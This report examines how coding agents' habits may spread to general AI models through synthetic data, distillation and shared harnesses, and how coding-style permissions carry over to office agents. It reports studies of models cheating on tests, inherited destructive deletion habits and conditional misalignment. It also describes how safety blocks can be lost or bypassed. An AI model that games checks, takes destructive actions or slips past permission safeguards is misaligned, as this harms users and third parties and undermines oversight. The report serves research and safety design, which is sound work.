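Højmark and colleagues found that o3 followed graders' supposed preferences more closely as its training went on, which supports part of this argument. Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments also shows how far a model may go to get a high score. But Qi and colleagues found no sign that their model was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the task at hand. Their experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the concern about grading than for a takeover within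 three years.

The opposing case is that developers can confine a habit to the work it suits by mixing their training data, building separate models for separate products and correcting faults as they appear. *RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026) explains how mixed data could do this. When a model is rewarded for cheating in one environment, it learns both a general lesson, that cheating is fine, and a narrower one, that cheating is fine in tasks like this. Training in other environments cancels much of the general lesson but leaves parts of the narrow one. Betley presents this as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a proven account.

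*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of bad and harmless data can pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the bad data. Diluting the bad data may not prevent misbehaviour. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez found that models learned to cheat when only 1% of the examples in a fine-tuning dataset showed cheating. Later reinforcement learning made the cheating worse and spread it beyond the original task.

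Using separate models more reliably stops habits from spreading between products, at least while developers keep the models separate. A habit that Cursor's suggestion model learns from programmers can't pass directly to a chatbot that runs on a different model. But one model for everything is cheaper to maintain, and customers want coding ability in other products too. OpenAI released several models specially trained for Codex, then in March 2026 built their coding abilities into GPT-5.4, a general model.

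Targeted correction has a mixed record. To stop its models from mentioning goblins so often, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid them. The instruction was quick to add, but it only covered one product and left the habit in the model.

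A correction can also seem to work better than it does. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to undo most of the damage, and the model stayed well behaved through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the bad advice could misalign the model again.

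Inoculation prompts have side effects too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment in which a prompt meant to stop a model from picking up Spanish also changed how strongly it learned to write in capital letters. Inoculated traits sometimes appeared in the model's ordinary behaviour. The method also requires developers to know which habit they want to contain.

That is harder when paying customers like the habit. OpenAI investigated the goblins because users and employees found them strange. A programmer is unlikely to complain that an agent proceeded without asking, so the complaints would have to come from other users.

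## How behaviour passes from one AI model to the next

Developers replace their models every few months, but a new model usually inherits some behaviour from older ones, so a habit that suits programmers may outlast the model that learned it. For example, the goblin habit of OpenAI's older models reached GPT-5.5, perhaps partly because some of their answers had become training data.

Behaviour can pass between models by three routes. Developers train new models partly on synthetic data that older models wrote. They use distillation to copy abilities from a stronger model, which may belong to a rival. New models also train on text from the web, which now includes many transcripts and descriptions of earlier AIs.

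### The case for direct inertia

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026) argues that today's behaviour will strongly influence later models by default. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "direct inertia" for behaviour that passes from one model to another without anyone deciding that it should. The paper treats the inertia of companies, users and public norms separately.

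Behaviour can pass from one model to the next through synthetic data. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, keep the attempts that succeed, often with the written reasoning, and train the next model on them. Besides correct answers, these attempts show what the older model considered, when it stopped and how it explained itself, and the new model learns to imitate all of that.

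Forethought considers the objection that developers choose these attempts because they succeed, not because of any attitudes they express, and that the few examples meant to teach values are probably well tracked and easy to replace. It replies that tendencies have passed between models in experiments even when researchers tried to filter them out. In one case, a student model picked up one of its teacher's preferences, although the model filtering the data had been told what to look for.

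Forethought also relies on a theory called the persona selection model. In this theory, a language model that has only learned to continue text can imitate many kinds of writer, and training it to give a certain answer makes it more like a writer who would give that answer. If an older model wrote the answers, the new one learns to be like the older model in general. Forethought compares this to a biographer who gets to know someone by reading everything they wrote, though a new model trains on far more of its predecessors' text than any biographer could read.

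Web text may have a similar effect. If a model learns that it is Claude, it could take on traits that people attribute to Claude online. Forethought thinks that text about a named model could have more influence than text about AI in general, but that later training might remove much of the effect.

### Training on successful work

One of Forethought's main examples is an experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, one wrong test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The prompt told the model to pass every test, even if that meant writing special code for the wrong one, and the model cheated this way 28% of the time.

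The researchers kept only honest solutions and trained GPT-4o-mini on 146 of them, leaving out the instruction to cheat. The model then cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in, it cheated less.

The tendency was probably passed on through the written reasoning. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. One example included reasoning about adding a special case for a wrong test, but its final code was correct. A developer checking only the final code would have found nothing wrong.

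Training on the same data also increased cheating in GPT-4o. It reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, but by less than training with the instruction left in did. Azarbal and colleagues studied only one kind of task and did not test solutions without the reasoning. They think this effect is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat today. Their result is better evidence that checking outcomes can miss a tendency than that such tendencies usually survive.

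Keeping only successful attempts can also pass on an agent's habit of guessing, which it learns when no user is there to answer its questions. Suppose such an agent still stops to ask in 20 of 100 attempts, and those 20 fail because nobody answers. If 60 of the other 80 succeed, the next model is trained on 60 examples in which the agent never asks a question.

Developers may also train a model to give more consistent answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) finds that this training can amplify a bad trait if the model already shows it coherently, and recommends repeating safety tests afterwards.

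### Distillation and hidden signals

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without repeating all of its training. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of smaller Alibaba and Meta models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples from its own larger models.

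A student model can learn whatever its teacher's text shows, such as how long the answers are or how the teacher plans a task. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could also pick up traits the text did not appear to contain. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this kind of experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything other than such numbers, then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often answered "cat".

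Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed mainly between models with the same starting weights. A possible explanation is that the change that makes the teacher prefer cats also slightly alters the numbers it generates. A student with the same starting weights can learn to match those numbers through much the same change, and so acquires the preference too. In a model with different starting weights, the numbers and the preference need not be connected.

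Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even between matching models. They mostly used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Wolves appeared in 50% of one student model's answers when it was tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

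Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether those results had the same cause. If they did, hidden signals are unlikely to matter much when a developer trains all the weights of a new general model, but could matter more for the small, specialised models that companies make with LoRA.

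In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent's habits could pass to another model in a similar way. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained student models on the rest. After training, they gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which an agent could delete or archive.

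The student models chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The students' rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. When the agents could look around before acting and carry out their actions, 33.9% of the students' attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model. An AI reviewer removed only one of 1,200 training examples, and the students still picked up the destructive behaviour.

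The habit also passed from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student, though more weakly. The student chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, and one of the three runs scored below the original model. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results may share the weakness that Nief and colleagues identified.

Their control students may be more relevant to programmers' habits. One group learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, yet chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of the single-step trials. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the training data, which taught the students to commit immediately to one action, sometimes deletion. The teachers that favoured deletion wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model, and the control teachers used the same short form.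 When the control students could investigate freely before acting, they behaved much like the original model.

Quick commitment therefore passed between models without any hidden signal, because the training text showed it openly. But the new habits were only defaults, and the students nearly always complied when the instructions forbade deletion.

### Where the helpful assistant came from

The "helpful assistant" character is the clearest example of behaviour that most chatbots now share. Anthropic described an early version in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Its researchers wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing sample conversations between people and an imaginary AI, so that a model continuing the text would respond as that AI would.

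According to jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, a copy of the text, the AI was meant to be honest, polite, useful, attentive to people's feelings and "humble-but-knowledgeable". In one of its conversations, a person asks whether spaghetti needs salt, and the assistant asks whether they mean salt in the water. Others cover poems, a job interview, a friend's parenting and Python code.

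Anthropic then used distillation to make the prompt unnecessary. The researchers put the prompt before ordinary web text and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and ran a large model on the result. At each point, they recorded the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. They then trained models to give similar probabilities without the prompt, which made the assistant character the models' default.

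Others besides Anthropic had the idea. Players of the text game AI Dungeon were writing prompts for a friendly, helpful AI by 2020, and OpenAI was training InstructGPT to follow its customers' requests at about the same time. But ChatGPT made the character familiar. It reached a hundred million users within two months, and Google hurried out a rival, Bard, as *Differentiation and personality in AI models* recounts.

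Other developers soon had plenty of ChatGPT's text to learn from. The guidelines in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a volunteer project to create open training data, told contributors not to paste in text from ChatGPT. Later that year, *In-Context Alignment* (2023) paired 9,716 of the project's opening prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, instead of the volunteers' answers. It then used relevant pairs as examples to make Meta's untuned Llama 2 act as an assistant.

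In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that an early and rather careless choice became the template for later models. A language model learns to imitate the writers of its training text, but in 2021 there were no real AI assistants to imitate. The prompt describing the assistant listed some good qualities and left most of its character blank. Models filled the gaps partly from what people wrote about AI, and once ChatGPT was famous, much of that writing was about ChatGPT, so each generation of assistants helped to define the next.

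Today's models support this account only in part. *Differentiation and personality in AI models* agrees that OpenAI set the template but describes how rivals deliberately moved away from it. Early testers placed Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, left of centre politically and close to ChatGPT. Musk said that xAI would change this, and Grok's answers then moved towards his own views. Grok's early political leaning could have come from training on text by or about ChatGPT, but it could also have come from other web text.

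Anthropic also now describes Claude's character in much more detail than it once did. According to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 is more than 35,000 tokens long, perhaps 26,000 words. Anthropic uses it in training, so a short prompt no longer defines the character. In a comment on *the void*, a reader suggests that Claude may therefore depend less than other models on what people write about AI.

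Today's models differ more in personality than in basic role. Willison quotes Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as an example of AI personality. After refusing to reveal its system prompt, it wrote, "Is there something I can actually help you with today?" The tone is curt, but the model still offers to help. Grok, Claude and ChatGPT also present themselves as AIs that answer questions and do tasks. The template may have fixed that role, or developers may have kept it because customers wanted it.

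The assistant character also did not originate in a first market of programmers. Researchers chose it for general conversation before agents had any paying customers. In its instructions to people who helped train an assistant, Anthropic suggested eight tasks, including writing an essay, baking a cherry tart and comforting a parent. Only one, fixing a bug, involved programming.

### What models learn from writing about AI

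If models fill in their character from what people write, stories about dangerous AI could make them more dangerous. nostalgebraist thinks this is a real risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay but doubted that discussing future alignment problems has much effect on models.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training small language models from scratch. The models differed mainly in how much text about AI they trained on. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations and asked whether an AI assistant would take a safe action or a harmful one. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

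| Training text | Harmful choices, main questions | Harmful choices, questions without matching documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Adding more stories of misbehaviour had a small effect, and only on questions that resembled the stories. Stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to other questions.

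Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. They told the models in a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, then tested them. The model trained on ordinary text now made the harmful choice 34% of the time, while the one trained on extra positive text still did so only 9% of the time. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25, so about two thirds of the benefit remained.

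The harm from extra negative text did not last in the same way. After further training, the model that had seen more misbehaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has learned to recognise it. However, some of the harm persisted when they added the negative text only near the end of initial training.

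These results support Hubinger's doubt about stories of misbehaving AI, at least when developers later train against misbehaviour, but they also show that writing about AI can have a lasting effect. The models were far smaller than commercial ones and only had to choose between two options. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, bad behaviour persisted in programming tasks after training on chat, so these tests may overstate how well later training works for agents.

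### What a coding model could pass on

Forethought concedes that it is hard to say how strong direct inertia will be. It expects developers to have little trouble changing behaviour that is easy to notice and define, because they can train on examples of the opposite behaviour. Broad attitudes and goals that require high coherence could take much longer to change.

There is reasonable evidence that developers can change specific behaviour. xAI shifted Grok's political answers within a few updates. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of positive text by adding it only in the last 1% of their models' initial training.

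Broad attitudes are harder to study, partly because a new model can develop the same attitude as an older one without inheriting it. Flattery, for example, appeared in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison. Claude may have inherited some of this flattery from earlier assistants, or each version may have learned it afresh because people like agreeable answers.

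Of the behaviours programmers prefer, acting without asking could pass most directly to a general model. Successful coding attempts may contain few questions, and a student model can learn from its teacher's plans to commit quickly. Forethought's concession applies here, since a developer could add training examples of an office agent that checks before sending an email. But the developer has to know that the habit is a problem, and each new batch of successful coding work could reinforce the habit.

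A tendency to focus on whatever gets checked may be harder to remove. In the experiment with the wrong tests, it passed to the next model through reasoning even though every final answer was honest. The tendency may do little harm in programming when the tests are good, but in office work an agent could produce a report that meets every stated requirement and still misses what the reader needed to know. A developer looking for bad outcomes in its coding data would not find this tendency, and no single set of counterexamples would cover every form it could take.

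A coding model's brief, technical style could pass to a general model just as easily, but ordinary users would notice it at once and developers could correct it. Hidden preferences like those in the number experiments seem much less likely to reach a general model, especially one from another company.

Habits that show in a model's text pass most easily between companies. A rival that trained on transcripts of Claude Code could copy how it plans, tests and reports its work. *Differentiation and personality in AI models* finds that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex "feel like siblings", even though their makers' chatbots have distinct personalities. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because both companies sell to the same programmers and can study each other's products.

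The rules on which files an agent may open and when it must wait for approval are in the harness, the software that runs the model. Training data cannot pass these rules on, so a new model gets them only if a developer runs it in the same harness.

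## How coding tools set the interfaces and permissions of other agents

A company that wants an agent for office work can reuse the harness of a coding agent instead of writing a new one. The office agent then gets the harness's tools, memory and permissions, which are set in program code and don't depend on what its model learned in training.

### What a harness decides

Suppose a user asks an office agent to find an invoice and send it to a customer. The model writes a request to search the mailbox, in a format the harness recognises. The harness checks whether the search is permitted, runs it and adds the results to the model's input. The model then requests the next step. It can send the invoice if the harness has a tool for sending email, but if the harness only has a tool for saving drafts, the user has to press "send".

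The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what it can do. Claude Code has 43, while Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines of code, has one. That tool runs any command a person could type, so the agent can do almost anything the computer allows.

The harness also decides which actions need the user's approval. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in auto mode, a second model checks most of the riskier actions in place of the user. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. An agent that rarely stops to ask may have learned this in training, or it may be responding to its harness, which is much easier to change.

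Finally, the harness controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can still read. A long task can produce more text than the model can read at once, so most harnesses replace the older part with a summary. If a programmer tells Claude Code "don't push" (don't upload the changes), auto mode blocks uploads. But the checking model finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, so the block can be lost if the summary leaves the instruction out. Anthropic recommends writing a permanent rule when the user needs a guarantee. An office worker who tells an agent "don't email the client before Friday" could run into the same problem without knowing that such rules exist.

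### What eleven harnesses share

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026 and finds that two shared formats had become common.

The first is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to use a separate program such as a calendar or a database. Connecting 10 agents to 100 programs could take 1,000 separate pieces of software without a standard, but only 110 with one, because each agent and each program needs only its own half of the connection. Eight of the eleven harnesses supported MCP.

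Nine of them supported skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of work, such as preparing a monthly expenses report. Each folder contains a file called SKILL.md, written mostly in ordinary language. The harness usually shows the model only the skill's name and description until the model needs the rest. Many harnesses also read AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for any agent working on a project, such as how to run its tests.

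Some of the resemblance comes from direct copying. Claude Code has "hooks", points at which it runs a user-supplied program, for example to inspect a command before the agent runs it. OpenAI's Codex adopted nearly the same names for these points, such as PreToolUse and SessionStart. It can also import a user's saved Claude Code sessions and offers to translate their settings. OpenCode, an open-source rival, looks for skills in Claude Code's folder. The harness Hermes has comments in its code crediting OpenCode and Codex for some of its methods.

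Barbaste and colleagues had also studied eight of the systems in April, so they could see how quickly features spread. In April, user-programmable hooks were a distinctive feature of Claude Code. By July, nine of the eleven harnesses had hooks or something similar. All four harnesses from model developers also had a mode in which the agent plans without changing anything, up from two in April.

The researchers chose the eleven harnesses to cover a range of designs, levels of maturity and market positions. Four came from model developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral) and seven were open-source projects. Because the researchers chose for variety, the share that supported skills (nine out of eleven) is not an estimate of how common skills are among all harnesses. They found more than two dozen others in active development. One of the eleven, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant included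 for contrast. Of the ten coding agents, eight supported skills and seven supported MCP.

Source code shows which formats a harness can read, but not how often people use them or whether they make the agent work better. For Claude Code, the researchers relied on a copy of the code that had circulated since March, so they may have missed later changes. The sample is almost entirely coding agents, so it can't show whether other agents follow the same conventions. The histories of particular products are better evidence of that.

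### From coding agents to general agents

Anthropic openly reuses its coding agent in a toolkit for building other agents. According to its *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025), the company first built Claude Code to make its own developers more productive, but it has since become "far more than a coding tool". Anthropic renamed the toolkit from the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK to reflect uses beyond coding, according to its *Migration guide*. The *Agent SDK overview* still describes the toolkit as "Claude Code as a library", meaning code that other programs can include.

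Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* introduces Cowork, the company's office agent, as a way to bring Claude Code's abilities to "knowledge work beyond coding". VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* reports that Anthropic built it on the Agent SDK, so Cowork and Claude Code have the same underlying architecture.

OpenClaw is an example from outside the large companies. People message it through WhatsApp, Slack and more than a dozen other services, and Barbaste and colleagues use it to check whether their findings hold beyond coding. But OpenClaw's *Pi integration architecture* explains that it embeds Pi, a small open-source coding agent, in its own program. Pi also supports skills, so OpenClaw's support for them is weak evidence that a different kind of product arrived at the same format independently. OpenClaw's support for MCP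 must have another source, because Pi's developer rejects the protocol.

Pi's design also assumes that its users can read code. The software developer Armin Ronacher describes Pi and OpenClaw as "malleable like clay", because users can ask the agent to write new features. A programmer can read the new code before relying on it, but someone who uses OpenClaw to answer messages may have to trust it without checking.

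OpenClaw did not inherit Pi's permissions, though. Pi runs its built-in tools without asking because, according to its documentation, a partial barrier would give users a false sense of security. OpenClaw added its own controls, including approval for some browser actions and for new people who try to message the agent. A company can reuse the part of a harness that runs the model and still write new rules about what the model may do.

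The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts the shared formats outside the companies that created them. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, set it up in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced that it would start with MCP from Anthropic, AGENTS.md from OpenAI and goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. (Barbaste and colleagues date goose's transfer to April 2026.) According to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation to be new home for MCP*, developers had by then created more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to a service or source of data. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol. In 2026 the foundation announced another 97 members. Broad membership gives companies outside programming a way to ask for changes, but more companies also have to agree to them.

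Of MCP, skills and AGENTS.md, only AGENTS.md clearly originated in coding tools. OpenAI and other makers of coding agents designed it for software projects. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, three months before the public preview of Claude Code, and the first MCP connectors included Google Drive and Slack as well as programming tools. When Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, its examples included making spreadsheets and slides. Programmers probably did more to spread MCP and skills than to determine what they contain.

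### A rule that depends on undo

Permissions are more closely tied to programming than the formats are. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit most files in the user's project folder without asking. Programmers can accept this because version control software such as Git stores earlier versions of files, so a bad edit is easy to undo.

Git can restore only what someone has saved in it, so Anthropic's Claude Code checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the checking model. By default, it also blocks force pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared history, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

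A developer might apply the basic rule, that an agent may change anything in its workspace without asking, to an agent whose workspace is a mailbox, a travel account or a clinic's records.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Who could be harmed? | Can the user judge the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program file | Yes, if there is a saved version | The programmer and colleagues | Usually, by reading the change and running tests |
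| Archive an email | Yes | The user | Yes |
| Send an email | Only for a few seconds, if at all | The recipient and anyone it mentions | Yes, if they see the text and address |
| Book a flight | Depends on the fare | The travellers | The price, but perhaps not the conditions |
| Cancel a clinic appointment | Only if the slot is still free | The patient | Perhaps not, without knowing how urgent it is |
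| Change a dose in a medical record | The record, but not a dose already given | The patient | A doctor can, but a receptionist probably can't |

The rule still works for archiving an email, which is as safe as editing a file, but it fails when an action has effects outside the workspace. An agent that sends 40 emails a day and gets one in 200 wrong will send a bad one about once every five working days. Reviewing its work each evening would reveal the mistake but wouldn't unsend the email.

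The medical record is a harder case because its version history may be better than that of the programmer's files. Record systems commonly keep old entries and note who changed them, so a harness that checked only whether it could restore the data would treat a new dose as a safe edit. But a nurse could act on a wrong dose before anyone notices the error.

Programmers test new code, and a colleague may review it, before they release it to customers. By default, Claude Code's auto mode allows edits but blocks releases to live systems, which preserves this gap between changing something and relying on it. A mail agent designed on the same principle would write drafts freely but stop before sending them. If its developer copied only the rule about the workspace, the agent would be allowed to send them too.

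The people at risk also differ. A programmer who turns off approvals mostly endangers their own team's project and can decide whether the time saved is worth the risk, but the recipient of a confidential email and the patient with the wrong dose had no say. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* makes users responsible for any messages Claude sends and purchases it makes on their behalf. This gives users a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help someone whose details have already gone to a stranger.

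Anthropic's paid testers approved so many dangerous commands that asking about every action would not solve the problem. Developers could instead let users undo actions. A mail agent could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a travel-booking agent could reserve a refundable ticket until the customer confirms it. Some coding agents already do something similar with files. OpenCode, for example, saves a hidden copy of the project at each step, even if the programmer has saved nothing.

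Reviewing an agent's work afterwards also requires a reliable record of what it did. A programmer can use Git to list every changed line, but nothing equivalent covers a mailbox, a calendar and a booking site together. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) examined three harnesses, including Pi and the general-purpose Deep Agents, and found that none kept an auditable history of how it produced its results. Barbaste and colleagues, by contrast, describe Pi's session log as a complete audit trail. The two studies may apply different standards, since a log can list every action without letting an outsider verify it or trace a result back to its cause.

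### What general agents allow in late 2026

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called Claude Code's existing default permissions "purposefully conservative", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic gives Claude Code new 'auto mode'*. By late November 2026, auto mode was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

Anthropic is extending a similar default to work outside programming. According to its *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, automatic approval is gradually becoming the default for Cowork on Team plans. On Enterprise plans, most new tasks still start with manual approval, but tasks started from Cowork's panel in the Chrome browser start with automatic approval, so an employee can get different defaults from the same agent.

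Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, has stricter limits. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions it must not take in any mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails.

| | Cowork | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Becoming automatic on Team plans, mostly manual on Enterprise plans | Automatic in the Cowork panel |
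| Permanent deletion | Asks first, except when controlling the screen | Prohibited |
| Purchases | Anthropic advises manual approval | Prohibited |
| Sending messages | Anthropic advises manual approval | Anthropic advises close review or manual approval |

Anthropic has clearly considered which actions users can't undo, but it treats them differently. Both products have a fixed safeguard for deleting files, while the safeguards for sending messages depend mainly on the automatic check and on whether the user has chosen manual approval. Most office workers probably send a message to the wrong person more often than they delete a file by accident.

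The exception for controlling the screen shows how a safeguard can depend on the tools an agent uses. Cowork can detect a call to its own deletion tool and stop it. When Claude works by clicking on the screen, emptying the bin is a click like any other, which is probably why the protection doesn't apply. Permissions for connected services have a similar gap. If a user sets a connector's tool to "Always allow", automatic approval doesn't check what the tool does unless the connector's maker has marked it as destructive.

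WorkBuddy, an office agent from another company, starts more cautiously. It offers Default Permissions and Full Access. WorkBuddy's *Permission Modes* recommends the default for everyday documents and spreadsheets, and Full Access only briefly, for running trusted scripts repeatedly in an isolated folder. It also warns users whose computers hold important files without backups. The programmer's rule depends on having a saved version to restore, which many office workers don't have.

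Anthropic also sets a different default for medical work. Organisations that have set up Claude Code for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in Manual mode. This shows that one harness can have different defaults for different customers, though it doesn't make a clinic's agent safe.

The Agent SDK also starts in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another mode. If an action needs approval and the developer hasn't provided a way to approve it, the harness blocks it. A company that builds a booking agent on Claude Code's technology must therefore decide what the agent may do. Until a recent version, some agents built this way could start in auto mode instead.

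### Rules that are easier to change

Many rules that were once in prompts are moving into settings. For example, coding agents have often been instructed never to commit, or save, a new version of a project unless the user asks. The model could overlook this instruction, and every user of the product got the same one. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex's newest prompts had replaced this rule with switches in the software, and that Mistral had removed a similar rule from its agent.

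A setting is easier to inspect than a behaviour learned in training, and the harness can enforce it whatever the model outputs. Settings can also vary between customers. Codex lets an employer set limits that individual users can't override, so a hospital could forbid something that a software company allows. Developers can change defaults quickly, as Anthropic did when it switched Claude Code from Manual to auto mode. It made that change to suit programmers, but could reverse it just as quickly for other users.

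But people often leave settings alone, and they can choose only from those a developer has provided. The available rules still reflect programming. Hermes, which is both a coding agent and a personal assistant, always refuses a short list of commands, including ones that erase a disk or shut down the computer. OpenCode uses a list of about 130 commands to help determine how far an approval extends, so that approving one "git commit" can cover later ones. An office manager would want to limit messages to people outside the company, or bookings above a certain price, but someone would have to add those categories first.

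Shared formats also make it easier to leave a product that fits badly. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which measures how often coding agents use the skills they have, tested identical skill files in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, and only the folder had to change. The study also ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in each other's harnesses, using a service that translated between the two companies' systems. A firm that has written 50 skills for one agent could therefore move them to another without rewriting them, although the new agent might use them less reliably.

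In the earlier example of two competing products, compatibility let everyone use the product they preferred and still benefit from the full network. Skills and MCP may do the same for agents, by letting a hospital, for example, choose a more cautious harness without losing its connections to other software. These shared formats make it easier to switch vendors, but the formats themselves become harder to replace as more skills and connectors depend on them.

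That would matter if a format left out something later users needed. MCP lets a connector's maker label each tool, and the 2025 version distinguished destructive changes from ones that only add something. Sending an email destroys nothing, so a maker could correctly label it non-destructive even though it can't be undone. The protocol could carry a separate label for irreversible actions, but it would help only if thousands of connectors used it and harnesses responded to it.

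## How defaults get overturned, before AI and in AI

Getting the makers of thousands of MCP connectors to add a new label would be slow, because each would gain little until the others did the same. Railway companies in the American South had a similar problem in the 1880s, and they solved most of it in two days.

### Railway gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. The most common gauge today, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from the mines around Newcastle in northern England, where most tramways had a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches. The engineer George Stephenson had run his early locomotives there. When he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in the late 1820s, he used the gauge he knew, adding half an inch to give the wheels more room. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000) reports that many American engineers visited that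 railway and took its gauge home with the rest of its technology.

Others concluded only that a railway should be about five feet wide. A South Carolina line chose 5 feet, partly because it was a round number. The promoters of an early Ohio line bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and laid 4-foot-10-inch track to fit it. Later lines usually matched their neighbours, so regions adopted the gauge of one early railway. In 1865, a train could reach an average of only 18% of North America's track without meeting a different gauge.

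Railways at first used adapters to cope with different track gauges. Some laid a third rail so that trains of two gauges could share a route. Others used steam hoists to lift each car while workers swapped its wheels. This took a few minutes per car but much longer for a full train. The mismatched cars also had to run slowly and could tip over on curves (Gross, 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*).

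These delays became more costly as traffic grew. Two large railways in the western South converted from 5 feet to the standard gauge in 1881 and 1885, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. But a railway deep inside the region would have lost by converting alone, since its neighbours' trains could no longer have used its track. The remaining companies therefore agreed to convert together. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, their workers moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run on both.

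The companies coordinated the change through the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel they had formed in 1875 to keep freight prices up. Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $90 a mile. Puffert cites an estimate of $150 a mile, which would bring the total to about $2 million. One railway spent about 1.6 times what the breaks in gauge had been costing it each year, so the work should have paid for itself in under two years. The conversion was cheap because Southern track was lightly built and the rails had to move only a short distance. By comparison, a line that narrowed its track from 6 feet in 1871 spent over $1,000 a mile, not counting locomotives and cars.

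The cartel gave the companies a forum for agreeing on the conversion and let them charge enough to recover their costs. Gross suggests that without it, or a wave of mergers, the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale. The railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56% on the shorter of 52 routes from northern ports, at the expense of steamships. Shippers gained less because the cartel did not lower its rates, and Gross found no sign that the conversion increased total shipments.

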